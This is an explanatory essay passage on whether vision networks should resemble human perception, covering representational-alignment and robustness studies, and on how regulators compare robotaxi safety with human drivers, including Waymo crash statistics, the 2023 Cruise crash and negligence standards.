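Researchers can measure how closely a network resembles people in its internal features as well as in its answers. For example, they show people pictures of a lizard, a dog and a leaf and ask which is the odd one out. Most people would choose the leaf. Researchers then compare the lists of features the network computes for the three pictures, and count the picture left out of the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. Agreement over many triplets shows how similarly the network and people group things, which researchers call representational alignment.

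Arranging concepts as people do is different from sharing people's errors. A network that places huskies next to malamutes and far from teapots will tend to give a sensible wrong answer when it fails on a husky, but its arrangement of concepts is little help in predicting which huskies it will fail on. Clear could arrange people, dogs and lampposts exactly as we do and still miss a woman carrying an umbrella.

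*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) separately measures whether a model reproduces the spread of answers that different people give to the same picture, whether it errs on the same pictures as people do, and whether it goes by shape when shape and texture conflict. People choose the shape about 96% of the time, yet the error consistency between two people is only about 0.39, so sharing a strong preference for shape evidently doesn't make two observers fail on the same pictures.

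People's record on new inputs is a reason to trust a system only if the system succeeds where people succeed. Much of the evidence is about similarity judgements instead, so it supports this argument only if systems with human-like concepts also succeed where people do.

### 491 models and a U-shaped curve

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, approached this question by treating learning as communication over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a dog than to a leaf?" If the two disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer gives the student

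1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. When they never disagree, each answer is worth one bit. When they disagree on 10% of comparisons, it is worth 0.53 bits, so the student needs almost twice as many answers. At 50% the answers are worthless. At 90% they are worth 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that the answers are usually reversed can reverse them back. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped curve, on which models very like or very unlike people would learn new categories from a few examples more easily than models in between.

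"Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning" compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. It found a U-shaped curve, in which the models that agreed most and least with people learned better from a few examples than those in between. A similar pattern appeared in the models' average accuracy on difficult pictures from ImageNet-A, from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and sculptures, and from a collection of black-and-white sketches.

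| | Five most human-like models | Five closest to average | Five least human-like models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Sucholutsky and Griffiths concluded that likeness is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The claim that it isn't necessary is well supported, since models of one design, BEiT, ranked very low in likeness but learned well from a few examples. A moderate increase in likeness could even be a bad sign if it moved a model from the left end of the curve to the middle.

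"Sufficient" is too strong a word for what a comparison of existing models can show, because the models differ in many ways at once. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that training first on a larger version of ImageNet raised both likeness to people and the ability to learn from few examples, so some of the apparent benefit of likeness may come from the extra training. They adjusted their correlations for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but this wouldn't remove every effect of the training data. The curve in the data also differs slightly from the one in the theory, where the lowest point lies where model and person disagree half the time. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured each model's distance from the average model, and a model can be less human-like than average without reversing human judgements.

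Another of their results bears on the third premise. They measured models' likeness to people on photographs of natural objects, and it predicted how well the models learned to classify similar photographs. The link was weaker for small grey pictures of clothes and weaker still for handwritten digits. The benefit of likeness shrank as the new pictures became less like the original photographs, but the argument depends on that benefit most when the pictures are unfamiliar.

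Later comparisons don't establish whether seeing as people do makes a model generalise better. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared vision models with brain scans of people looking at pictures. Models that generalised better resembled the human visual cortex more closely, and they also resembled one another. This would be expected if human-like vision improved a model, but equally if there were only a few good ways to see and both brains and successful models tended to arrive at them. In the second case, an engineer who picked the model with the best results on varied tests would get a human-like one without selecting for likeness. Likeness also doesn't help with every task. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), earlier researchers found that matching human similarity judgements helped systems retrieve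 related pictures but could make them worse at classifying, depending on whether the match concerned broad or fine distinctions.

### Training on human judgements of similarity

To find out whether likeness to human vision itself helps, researchers have to increase it in a model and measure the effect. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They began with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects. When they trained networks directly on these choices, the networks nearly always became worse at recognising ImageNet categories from a single example.

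They therefore used a large network called SigLIP as a teacher, after learning a simple transformation of its features that made its choices more like people's. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and people vary enough in their answers that no model could exceed about 67%. They then used the adjusted teacher to label ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures, applying softmax to the three similarities in each triplet to give each possible pair a probability.

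If the similarities are 2 for lizard and dog, 1 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for dog and leaf, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The leaf is the most likely odd one out, but the teacher's probabilities also show how uncertain that choice is. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities while keeping their weights close to their starting values.

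The training considerably changed how the students grouped pictures. One vision transformer had grouped lizards with plants and fruit because the pictures shared colours, textures and backgrounds, but after the training it grouped them with other animals. Its agreement with the majority of people rose from 36% to 68% on a new set of triplets of pictures from quite different categories. Individual people agreed with the majority 62% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, reached 61% without this training. The students also became less certain on triplets that people took longer to judge.

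Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each network's features and tested it on kinds of things missing from its training examples. For instance, a classifier that learned "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers might have to recognise poodles. Every student improved on all four of these tests. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points and a maximum of 9.5.

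This is better evidence than a correlation, because the same networks improved after the training. But the students learned from a very capable teacher as well as from human judgements, so the human judgements may not explain all of the improvement. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP as the teacher, without the adjustment towards human choices. Most of the improvement in learning from single examples remained, and the human judgements added a small but fairly consistent gain.

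The control also shows that concepts and performance are only loosely connected. In a follow-up experiment, 49 people rated the similarity of pairs of pictures on which two versions of one student disagreed most. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities computed by the version trained by the adjusted teacher, and at −0.12 with those computed by the other version. The other version seemed to separate pictures of the same thing by colour or style. By this measure, one network's concepts were far more human-like than the other's, but students of the two teachers differed only slightly in how well they learned from single examples.

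The other results are mixed. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures rose by 1.8 points on average, but SigLIP students got slightly worse. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, the training had a negligible or harmful effect on several altered versions of ImageNet. Other kinds of training can matter much more. A standard vision transformer scores 11.3% on ImageNet-A, and one with the human-similarity training scores 15.2%. CLIP, a model of the same size trained on captioned pictures, scores 50.0%. The captions also come from people, but they don't include judgments about which things are similar.

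Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how often the student networks were right, but not whether their remaining mistakes fell on pictures that people also get wrong. A safety engineer may not mind, since fewer errors on difficult pictures are welcome whichever errors remain. But the study supports only the claim that human similarity judgements are useful training data, especially for weaker models, which is narrower than the argument from the human record. It is still unknown whether the trained networks behave like people in conditions that nobody has tested.

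### Pictures made to divide the models

Researchers can test the third premise by searching for pictures on which a seemingly human-like system stops being human-like. Adversarially robust classifiers are good candidates. Engineers train them on pictures with tiny changes designed to cause errors, so that they still label the panda with invisible noise as a panda. Earlier studies found that stronger changes designed to mislead these classifiers often mislead people too, which suggests that the classifiers see somewhat as people do.

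Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four of these classifiers and searched for pictures that two of them would label differently. A search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier confidently labelled the picture as, say, a lion and another confidently labelled it as a race car. This produced 1,008 pictures, using eight categories and all six pairs of classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

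People largely agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. Their average had to be 50% because the two classifiers compared on each picture gave opposite answers, so a person who agreed with one always disagreed with the other. The result is informative because no classifier did better than its rivals. If one had drawn the line between categories where people draw it, it would have matched their choices about 86% of the time.

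This complication doesn't affect the results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robustness scores agreed with people no more often than the rest.

These pictures are not photographs, and Reznik and colleagues selected them for disagreement, so the figures don't measure how often such classifiers would differ from people on a road. They do show that a classifier can resemble people in one way and still differ greatly from them in others. Adversarial training makes a classifier's answers stable for pictures very close to real photographs. It doesn't teach the classifier where to draw the boundary between "lion" and "race car" among stranger pictures, although people still mostly agree on that boundary.

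Overall human-likeness doesn't predict robustness well either. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 models on 106 tests, including measures of how closely they matched human behaviour and brain activity. Average likeness correlated only weakly with resistance to adversarial attacks, but some individual measures, especially of how a model responds to texture or shape, predicted it strongly. An engineer could therefore use those measures as warning signs and ignore a general score for human-likeness.

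The robust classifiers had not received Muttenthaler and colleagues' training, so this result doesn't show that the training fails on strange pictures. Showing the same 1,008 pictures to their student models would be a good test of the third premise.

### If a person can see it

Engineers can also use human vision as a standard without building a system that resembles it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either, and turns this into requirements that software can check.

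Like Xu and colleagues, they needed a common scale for different changes. Even a single setting can help one picture and ruin another, since brightening improves a dark photograph and washes out a bright one. They therefore define

visual change = 0, if people can't see the change or it improves the picture

visual change = 1 − VIF, otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how good the altered picture looks to people compared with the original, where 1 means perfect quality. A higher visual change means the picture looks worse, although people can still recognise cars in some pictures with a visual change close to 1.

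Hu and colleagues tested how eight changes to a picture affect human recognition: frost, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression, and changes to brightness, contrast, colour channels and overall colouring. They chose these changes with the help of a checklist of hazards for computer vision. For each change, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures. About 2,000 people looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car, with five people judging every picture. The researchers then sorted the pairs by amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. Everything below that point is the human-tolerated range.

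The range appears in two requirements, which Hu and colleagues call correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation:

| | Correctness-preservation | Prediction-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must do within the range | Be right at least as often as on the original pictures | Keep its original answers at least as often as when the change is minimal |
| Needs correct labels for the test pictures | Yes | No |
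| Limit for frost on ImageNet pictures | 0.84 | 0.91 |

A system can preserve correctness without preserving its predictions. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 pictures right, and frost turns three right answers into wrong ones and three wrong answers into right ones. It still gets 95 right, so it preserves correctness. But six of its answers have changed, and if barely visible frost changes only one, it fails the requirement to preserve predictions. Classifiers can also rank very differently on the two requirements. Under JPEG compression, one classifier came second of seven for preserving correctness and last for preserving its predictions.

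Hu and colleagues checked 13 classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but many of the shortfalls were small. Adding frost to the pictures lowered ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars from 99.6% to 99.1%. The worst drop was on the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, where reduced contrast lowered one classifier's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%. The test is also harsher on machines than on people. The range of alterations that people are taken to tolerate extends until there is clear evidence that they do worse, but a classifier passes only if there is clear evidence that it does not. A classifier that did exactly as well on altered pictures as on originals would pass only about one time in 20.

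A follow-up suggests that the gap is nonetheless real. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 image changes over the whole range from the untouched picture to complete distortion. Networks fell further behind people than earlier tests had shown, because those tests used only a few fixed strengths. Some of these changes had similar effects on people, so engineers could need fewer human experiments.

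Under these requirements, a system must succeed where people do, but it need not make the same errors. Beyond a visual change of 0.84, it may still recognise cars through frost that defeats every driver, and within the range that people tolerate, it may use features that no person would notice. A reliabilist can accept this without conceding that machines must see as we do, because the human-tolerated range only determines which altered pictures belong in the test.

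The requirements don't rule out all non-human errors, though. They compare a system with its own performance on the original pictures, so a classifier that misses an obvious car in a clear photograph can pass if it misses that car equally often in the frosted version. In principle, a program that always answered "no car" would satisfy both requirements. Engineers therefore also need to limit the error rate on ordinary pictures.

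The thresholds also apply only to pictures similar to those used to measure them. Two random subsets of the ImageNet pictures gave nearly the same ranges as the full set, so engineers can reuse the results for new pictures of the same kind. But the frost limits of 0.84 and 0.91 fell to 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues expect a range to hold for road scenes from the same area and cameras of the same quality, so a new camera may require a new experiment with people.

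Such a test can also replace only part of the argument from the human record. It covers frost and blur of every tolerable strength, but somebody still has to think of frost and blur. None of the eight changes resembles putting reflective strips on a pedestrian's clothes. The argument was meant to offer some protection against changes that nobody had listed, which no list of changes can provide.

### Weak eyes, other sensors and harder tasks

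Even if likeness carried over to new conditions, it would bring human weaknesses as well as strengths. A detector that succeeded exactly where attentive drivers succeed would also fail in the fog where they fail. It might be safer than real drivers, who get tired and look at their phones, but it would detect hazards no better than an attentive driver. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with it may be undesirable in a technical system. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that models trained on human data may reproduce or amplify social biases. A network that copied one group's perception would also have that group's blind spots, like those in the face-matching study.

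Engineers could perhaps copy only the strengths of human vision by training a system on human judgements where people are known to do well and on measured outcomes elsewhere. But they would need to know in advance where people do well, and finding that out takes the same sort of testing that human-likeness was supposed to make less necessary.

The second premise also does not cover sensors that people lack. A thermal camera shows a warm pedestrian against a cold road on a night when a driver would see nobody, and radar measures distance and speed directly. Engineers can display these signals as pictures and ask people to interpret them, but people have no long record of doing so in all weathers, so trust in a car that relied on these sensors would have to rest on the car's own results.

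Human sight is the wrong model for some tasks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design, where they think a system should match the physical laws that govern molecules instead of how people picture them. Medical images fall in between. A program that detected only what radiologists do could save them time, but it could hardly point out a tumour that all of them would overlook.

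The argument is therefore most plausible for things that people recognise easily in familiar conditions. That still includes many cases, such as the pedestrian in good light whom Clear misses.

### Where the labels come from

A defender of human-likeness can reply that machines already depend on human judgement, because people decide what counts as a car, label the training pictures, and score the test. It would then seem inconsistent to rely on people's judgement of every answer but treat their way of seeing as optional.

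For some pictures the reply is right. Reznik and colleagues' images were not made by photographing a lion or a race car, so only human opinion can make "lion" the correct answer. A classifier that disagrees with everyone about such a picture is using the word differently from people, not misidentifying an animal, and that is a failure if its job is to sort pictures for people.

Whether a body is lying in the road or a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on how anyone labels the image. A biopsy can establish that a tumour is present even if no radiologist saw it on the scan. Engineers can train and score a system on facts like these without using human vision as the standard. People still choose what the system should detect, because they care about pedestrians and tumours, but that choice doesn't determine which features the system should use to detect them.

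Even when people supply the labels, a system trained on them usually learns from more than human eyesight. Hu and colleagues point out that labellers take as long as they need over each picture, whereas participants in the experiment had a fifth of a second. Labellers can also zoom in, consult a colleague or track down the photographer, as happened with ImageNet's sidewinder.

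## Self-driving cars: average safety or comparison with a careful driver

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now carry passengers in several American cities. Regulators can compare their average safety record with that of human drivers, or they can ask of each crash whether a careful person would have avoided it. The two tests can give different results. For example, a car that crashes less often than human drivers may still have crashes that a careful person would have avoided.

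The standard based on averages, which engineers call positive risk balance, requires an automated vehicle to cause no more harm on average than human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace it to a 2017 report by an ethics commission of the German transport ministry. The commission held that licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they could be expected to cause less harm than human driving. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider the standard necessary but not sufficient.

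Even this standard is hard to apply, because the human average covers old cars, icy roads and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. Better equipment can also make up for a bad computer driver. Suppose older cars have ten deaths per billion miles, and automatic emergency braking would lower that to seven, but letting the computer drive raises it to nine. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 10% fewer deaths than the average car, although the same car would be safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

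### The robotaxi record

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that regularly publishes its driverless mileage. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while Waymo estimates that people driving the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. Its cars also had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 estimated for human drivers.

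The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study started from crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. These include trivial scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the 22% of crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

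| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |

The two percentages nearly match, even though they are based on very different human crash rates. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS study puts it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars do much better than either benchmark, but a car only 20% safer than people could pass or fail depending on which benchmark the regulator chose.

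About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, which left fewer people to injure. The results also apply only to Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates because those companies don't publish their mileage.

Deaths are harder to compare, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation would suggest. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study. Human drivers were involved in about 2.2 per 100 million miles, or 1.1 over the distance Waymo covered, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. At the same rate, 271 million miles would bring about six. Any fatal crashes would be among Waymo's three or so serious crashes, but the company does not list deaths separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant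 result. If none of the three was fatal, there would be strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fatal crashes less often, but if all three were, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

### Five points about the Cruise crash

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that such statistics will not decide whether the public accepts robotaxis. He expects people who read about a bad crash to ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. Most drivers consider themselves better than average, and they won't have to prove it. This comparison leaves out the crashes that robotaxis prevented, since those don't make the news.

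His main example is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Koopman makes five points about the robotaxi's conduct:

1. It accelerated towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk, expecting her to be gone when it arrived. This probably broke a Californian traffic rule, but the human driver in the next lane did the same.
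2. It registered the collision in the next lane but did not react until she appeared in its own lane several seconds later. An inattentive person might have done no better.
3. It had time to stop before hitting her, but only by reacting faster than an alert human driver could. It hit her at nearly full speed.
4. Neither the car nor its support team seems to have called the emergency services. A passer-by did.
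5. It lost track of her after the impact, started moving again to pull over, and dragged her along the street.

Koopman thinks a well-designed robotaxi would have got all five right. He guesses that most readers will find the fifth hardest to forgive, because any reasonable driver would have remembered running someone over a few seconds earlier and would have felt the obstruction under the wheels.

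The fifth mistake is a clear non-human error, but the third may matter as much for safety. If the car had used its full reaction speed, it might never have hit her. That failure is excusable by comparison with a human driver, because no human could have stopped in time either. Someone who wants machines to be as safe as possible should therefore hold them to a higher standard than a careful driver.

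Cruise's driverless programme ended after the crash. Teoh and colleagues say that this crash and one in 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were each enough to damage public confidence and end a programme. This fits Koopman's prediction, though Cruise was also accused of hiding the dragging from regulators, which would have damaged trust in it whatever kind of mistake the car had made. A more recent crash involving a Waymo may test the prediction more clearly. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). On Koopman's account, the public reaction should depend on whether people think they could have avoided him.

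### How people react to avoidable mistakes

Experiments support part of the prediction. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid. The aid missed easy-to-see targets for some participants and difficult ones for others. Participants who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less, overruled it more often on the difficult ones, where they needed it most, and performed worse.

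People also look harder for ways a machine could have prevented a crash. De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, described accidents in which another vehicle was at fault. When the innocent vehicle was automated, participants were more likely to consider what it might have done differently, and they held its manufacturer more liable than they held a human driver in the same position. Koopman describes a similar reaction, but the standard here seems stricter than what a person would have managed.

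But people don't always judge machines more harshly. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about cars in which a person and a computer share control. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the computer less than the person. In the experiment with AI-drawn diagrams, people who saw a tool's overall record likewise paid nearly as much for it when it failed on easy cases.

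A large enough improvement in safety might also outweigh the bad stories. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe. By its own figures, Waymo is between these levels, with roughly a nineteenth of the human rate of serious crashes. Koopman accepts that proof of a tenfold or hundredfold reduction in deaths might make people more forgiving, but he expects how individual crashes look to matter more than the numbers.

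### Forty strange deaths

Koopman tests how far averages can justify a system by imagining robotaxis a thousand times safer than human drivers. Deaths on American roads fall from 40,000 a year to 40, but all 40 are horrific, and no human driver would have caused any of them. If a person had driven that way, everyone would have assumed they meant to kill. Koopman thinks this outcome is unlikely and grants that someone might argue for accepting it.

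Rejecting these cars because the remaining deaths look strange would result in 39,960 more deaths a year. An understandable mistake by the driver is no benefit to the people killed in ordinary crashes or to their families. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, makes a milder version of this argument about today's robotaxis. In a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive, he asks people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of one viral video.

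Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares robotaxis to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. He contrasts this with a writer's claim that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the testing of automated cars has caused. The second comparison is weak as stated, because cancer patients also die during successful drug trials, and what matters is whether more of them die with the drug than without it. But drug trials also have a control group and patients who consent, while pedestrians have not agreed to take part in the testing of automated cars.

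Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a second thought experiment, which is harder to dismiss. Deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. Human drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians of all ages in 2022, so children on foot would be much less safe than they are now. Their parents could understand that the cars save 30,000 lives and still object.

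If the 40 strange deaths could happen to anyone, everybody's risk falls a thousandfold, so a person choosing beforehand would have good reason to accept the cars. In the school example, however, some people become safer at the expense of others. The deaths are objectionable because of who dies and how easily the company could have prevented them, and they would be just as objectionable if the cars made the same mistakes as careless human drivers.

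Strange errors may still be a warning that next year's total could be higher. Millions of human drivers mostly fail independently, so the number of deaths they cause changes slowly from year to year. Koopman and Widen point out that a fleet with the same computer driver in every car can fail all at once, for example after a faulty software update or during a power cut that turns off the traffic lights. A record of 40 deaths is less reassuring if nobody knows what caused them and every car has the same flaw. But this is a reason to doubt the forecast of 40, which we take as given in the thought experiment.

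Koopman would also deny that the only choice is between these cars and none. He wants companies to fix the pattern, and says that acceptance will start with cars that save somewhat fewer lives at first but meet other requirements. That is reasonable if the repair takes a month, but if it takes ten years, far more people would die than "somewhat fewer" suggests. He does not say how many lives it would be right to give up.

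### Negligence and the average

Koopman's prediction about what the public will accept could be true even if the public is being unreasonable. Koopman and Widen also argue on moral and legal grounds that a better average safety record does not excuse negligent driving. Negligence means taking less care than an ordinarily prudent person would in the same circumstances. In their example, a car drives itself through a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crosswalk while its owner is asleep. A human driver who did this would probably be found negligent, and Koopman and Widen want the law to judge the computer by the same standard and hold the manufacturer responsible.

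They compare the manufacturer to a person who has saved a thousand lives but still has no right to commit one homicide. Courts decide guilt on the facts of the case and consider a good record only when choosing the penalty. This comparison seems right about what the manufacturer owes the victim, but it doesn't settle whether the cars should be on the road. A state can make a company pay for every negligent crash and still license a fleet that halves the number of deaths, just as hospitals compensate patients for surgical errors and continue to perform surgery.

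Negligent errors and non-human errors overlap only partly. Running a red light, for example, is both negligent and very human, and human-like vision would not prevent it. But this legal standard does distinguish Fog from Clear, although both detectors miss 1% of pedestrians. A driver who hits a visible pedestrian in good light has usually been careless, while a driver who hits someone hidden by fog may have done nothing wrong if they were driving at a suitable speed. Clear's misses would therefore look negligent in court, and most of Fog's would not.

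Koopman and Widen list avoiding negligence as one of six criteria for an acceptable automated vehicle:

- a positive risk balance under comparable conditions
- no transfer of risk to vulnerable groups
- no negligent driving by the computer
- compliance with the industry's own safety standards
- compliance with regulations on specific risks
- attention to ethics and fairness

Koopman treats such criteria as thresholds, and a car has to pass all of them. He objects to any single score, including one that weights errors by severity, because a company could then offset extra danger to pedestrians with extra safety for passengers. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, despite the net saving of 900 lives.

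Thresholds avoid that trade, but someone has to measure whether a car meets them. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the data were compatible with anything from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. A strict ban on transferring risk might have kept the cars off the road. Waymo's later figures show nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 expected for human drivers. The more groups a regulator protects separately, the more often a car will appear to miss at least one group's threshold by chance.

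The ban on negligence also depends on measuring how often negligence occurs. Koopman and Widen ask manufacturers to minimise the rate of negligent crashes and keep negligent driving extremely rare, since no one can promise that it will never happen. A reliabilist can accept this as a strict limit on the error rate for one class of mistakes. Koopman and Widen also want the overall statistics to include crashes that were legally someone else's fault, because a careful driver avoids many of those. For example, a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind repeatedly without ever being legally at fault.

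### What the law asks for

British law combines both tests. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The government announced plans in 2025 to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from 2026.

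The first aim is stricter than a positive risk balance, because careful and competent drivers are not drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles on average, but careful ones have only two. A robotaxi with three would have a positive risk balance but fail the British standard. Nobody knows the actual crash rate for careful drivers. Police can record which drivers in crashes were drunk or distracted, but no one records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. On the IIHS figures, a careful driver would have to avoid 68% of the average driver's crashes to match Waymo.

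British courts have long used almost the same phrase to judge individual drivers, who commit dangerous driving if their driving falls far below what people expect of a competent and careful driver. The 2024 Act refers to a level of safety, which is an average over many journeys, so a car could reach that level and occasionally do something no careful driver would do.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, comes closer to judging each crash. It forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and where it has no more specific rule, it requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. Its guidance includes a model of such a driver, who needs 0.4 seconds to perceive a danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres. Testers can use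 the model to work out which collisions such a driver would have avoided when another car cuts in. The standard applies only to the car's behaviour, so a system with non-human vision can pass. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving also use the competent and careful driver as a benchmark.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) treats a specific behaviour or design flaw as a safety defect when the agency can link it to a pattern of harmful events. NHTSA has not usually weighed such defects against a vehicle's overall record. One recall concerned cars that their maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. This approach can miss driving that is poor in general. Koopman gives the example of a fleet that drives as well as an average 18-year-old,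 which might make a city's roads more dangerous than they are today without showing any single flaw that a regulator could order the company to fix.

Several of the patterns involve perception. A robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the rear half, and drove into it. In 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo over collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and noted that a competent driver would be expected to avoid such clearly visible objects. Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars the following year to correct how their software handled gates and chains. None of these crashes would noticeably change a fleet's rate of serious injuries, but each suggests that the software might overlook other things too.

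A more recent case shows that the comparison depends on how a careful driver is defined. Teoh and colleagues report that federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked to below 6 miles per hour before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo models that driver's response from the moment the danger becomes visible. Koopman objects to this kind of comparison because a good driver may already have slowed down after seeing a school and a crowd of children.

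Regulators can also act before anyone is hurt. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, calling its operation there an imminent hazard. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, so the company could not have used its excellent record there to answer the regulator's concern.

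### Blame and compensation

When a machine's mistake hurts someone, it can be hard to say who deserves blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that people are culpable only if they were aware of the likely consequences of their actions and how much those consequences matter morally. Nobody can foresee what a strange error will look like, so on their view the engineers lack that awareness.

Ignorance is often a poor excuse, because people can be at fault for failing to find out. A driver who never has the brakes checked can't plead ignorance when the brakes fail. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that no comparable check exists for strange errors. Without a general theory of what triggers these errors, they argue, the engineers didn't neglect any step that would have revealed the danger.

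They allow important exceptions. Many errors are not strange, and engineers who test for those carelessly, or ignore the results when deciding where to use the system, are partly to blame for the harm. Engineers also know by now that strange errors happen, even if they can't predict which ones, and are to blame if they make no allowance for them. In medicine, developers and hospitals that conceal the problem are to blame for harm that patients could not have foreseen. Patients may need to hear about strange errors before they consent to treatment.

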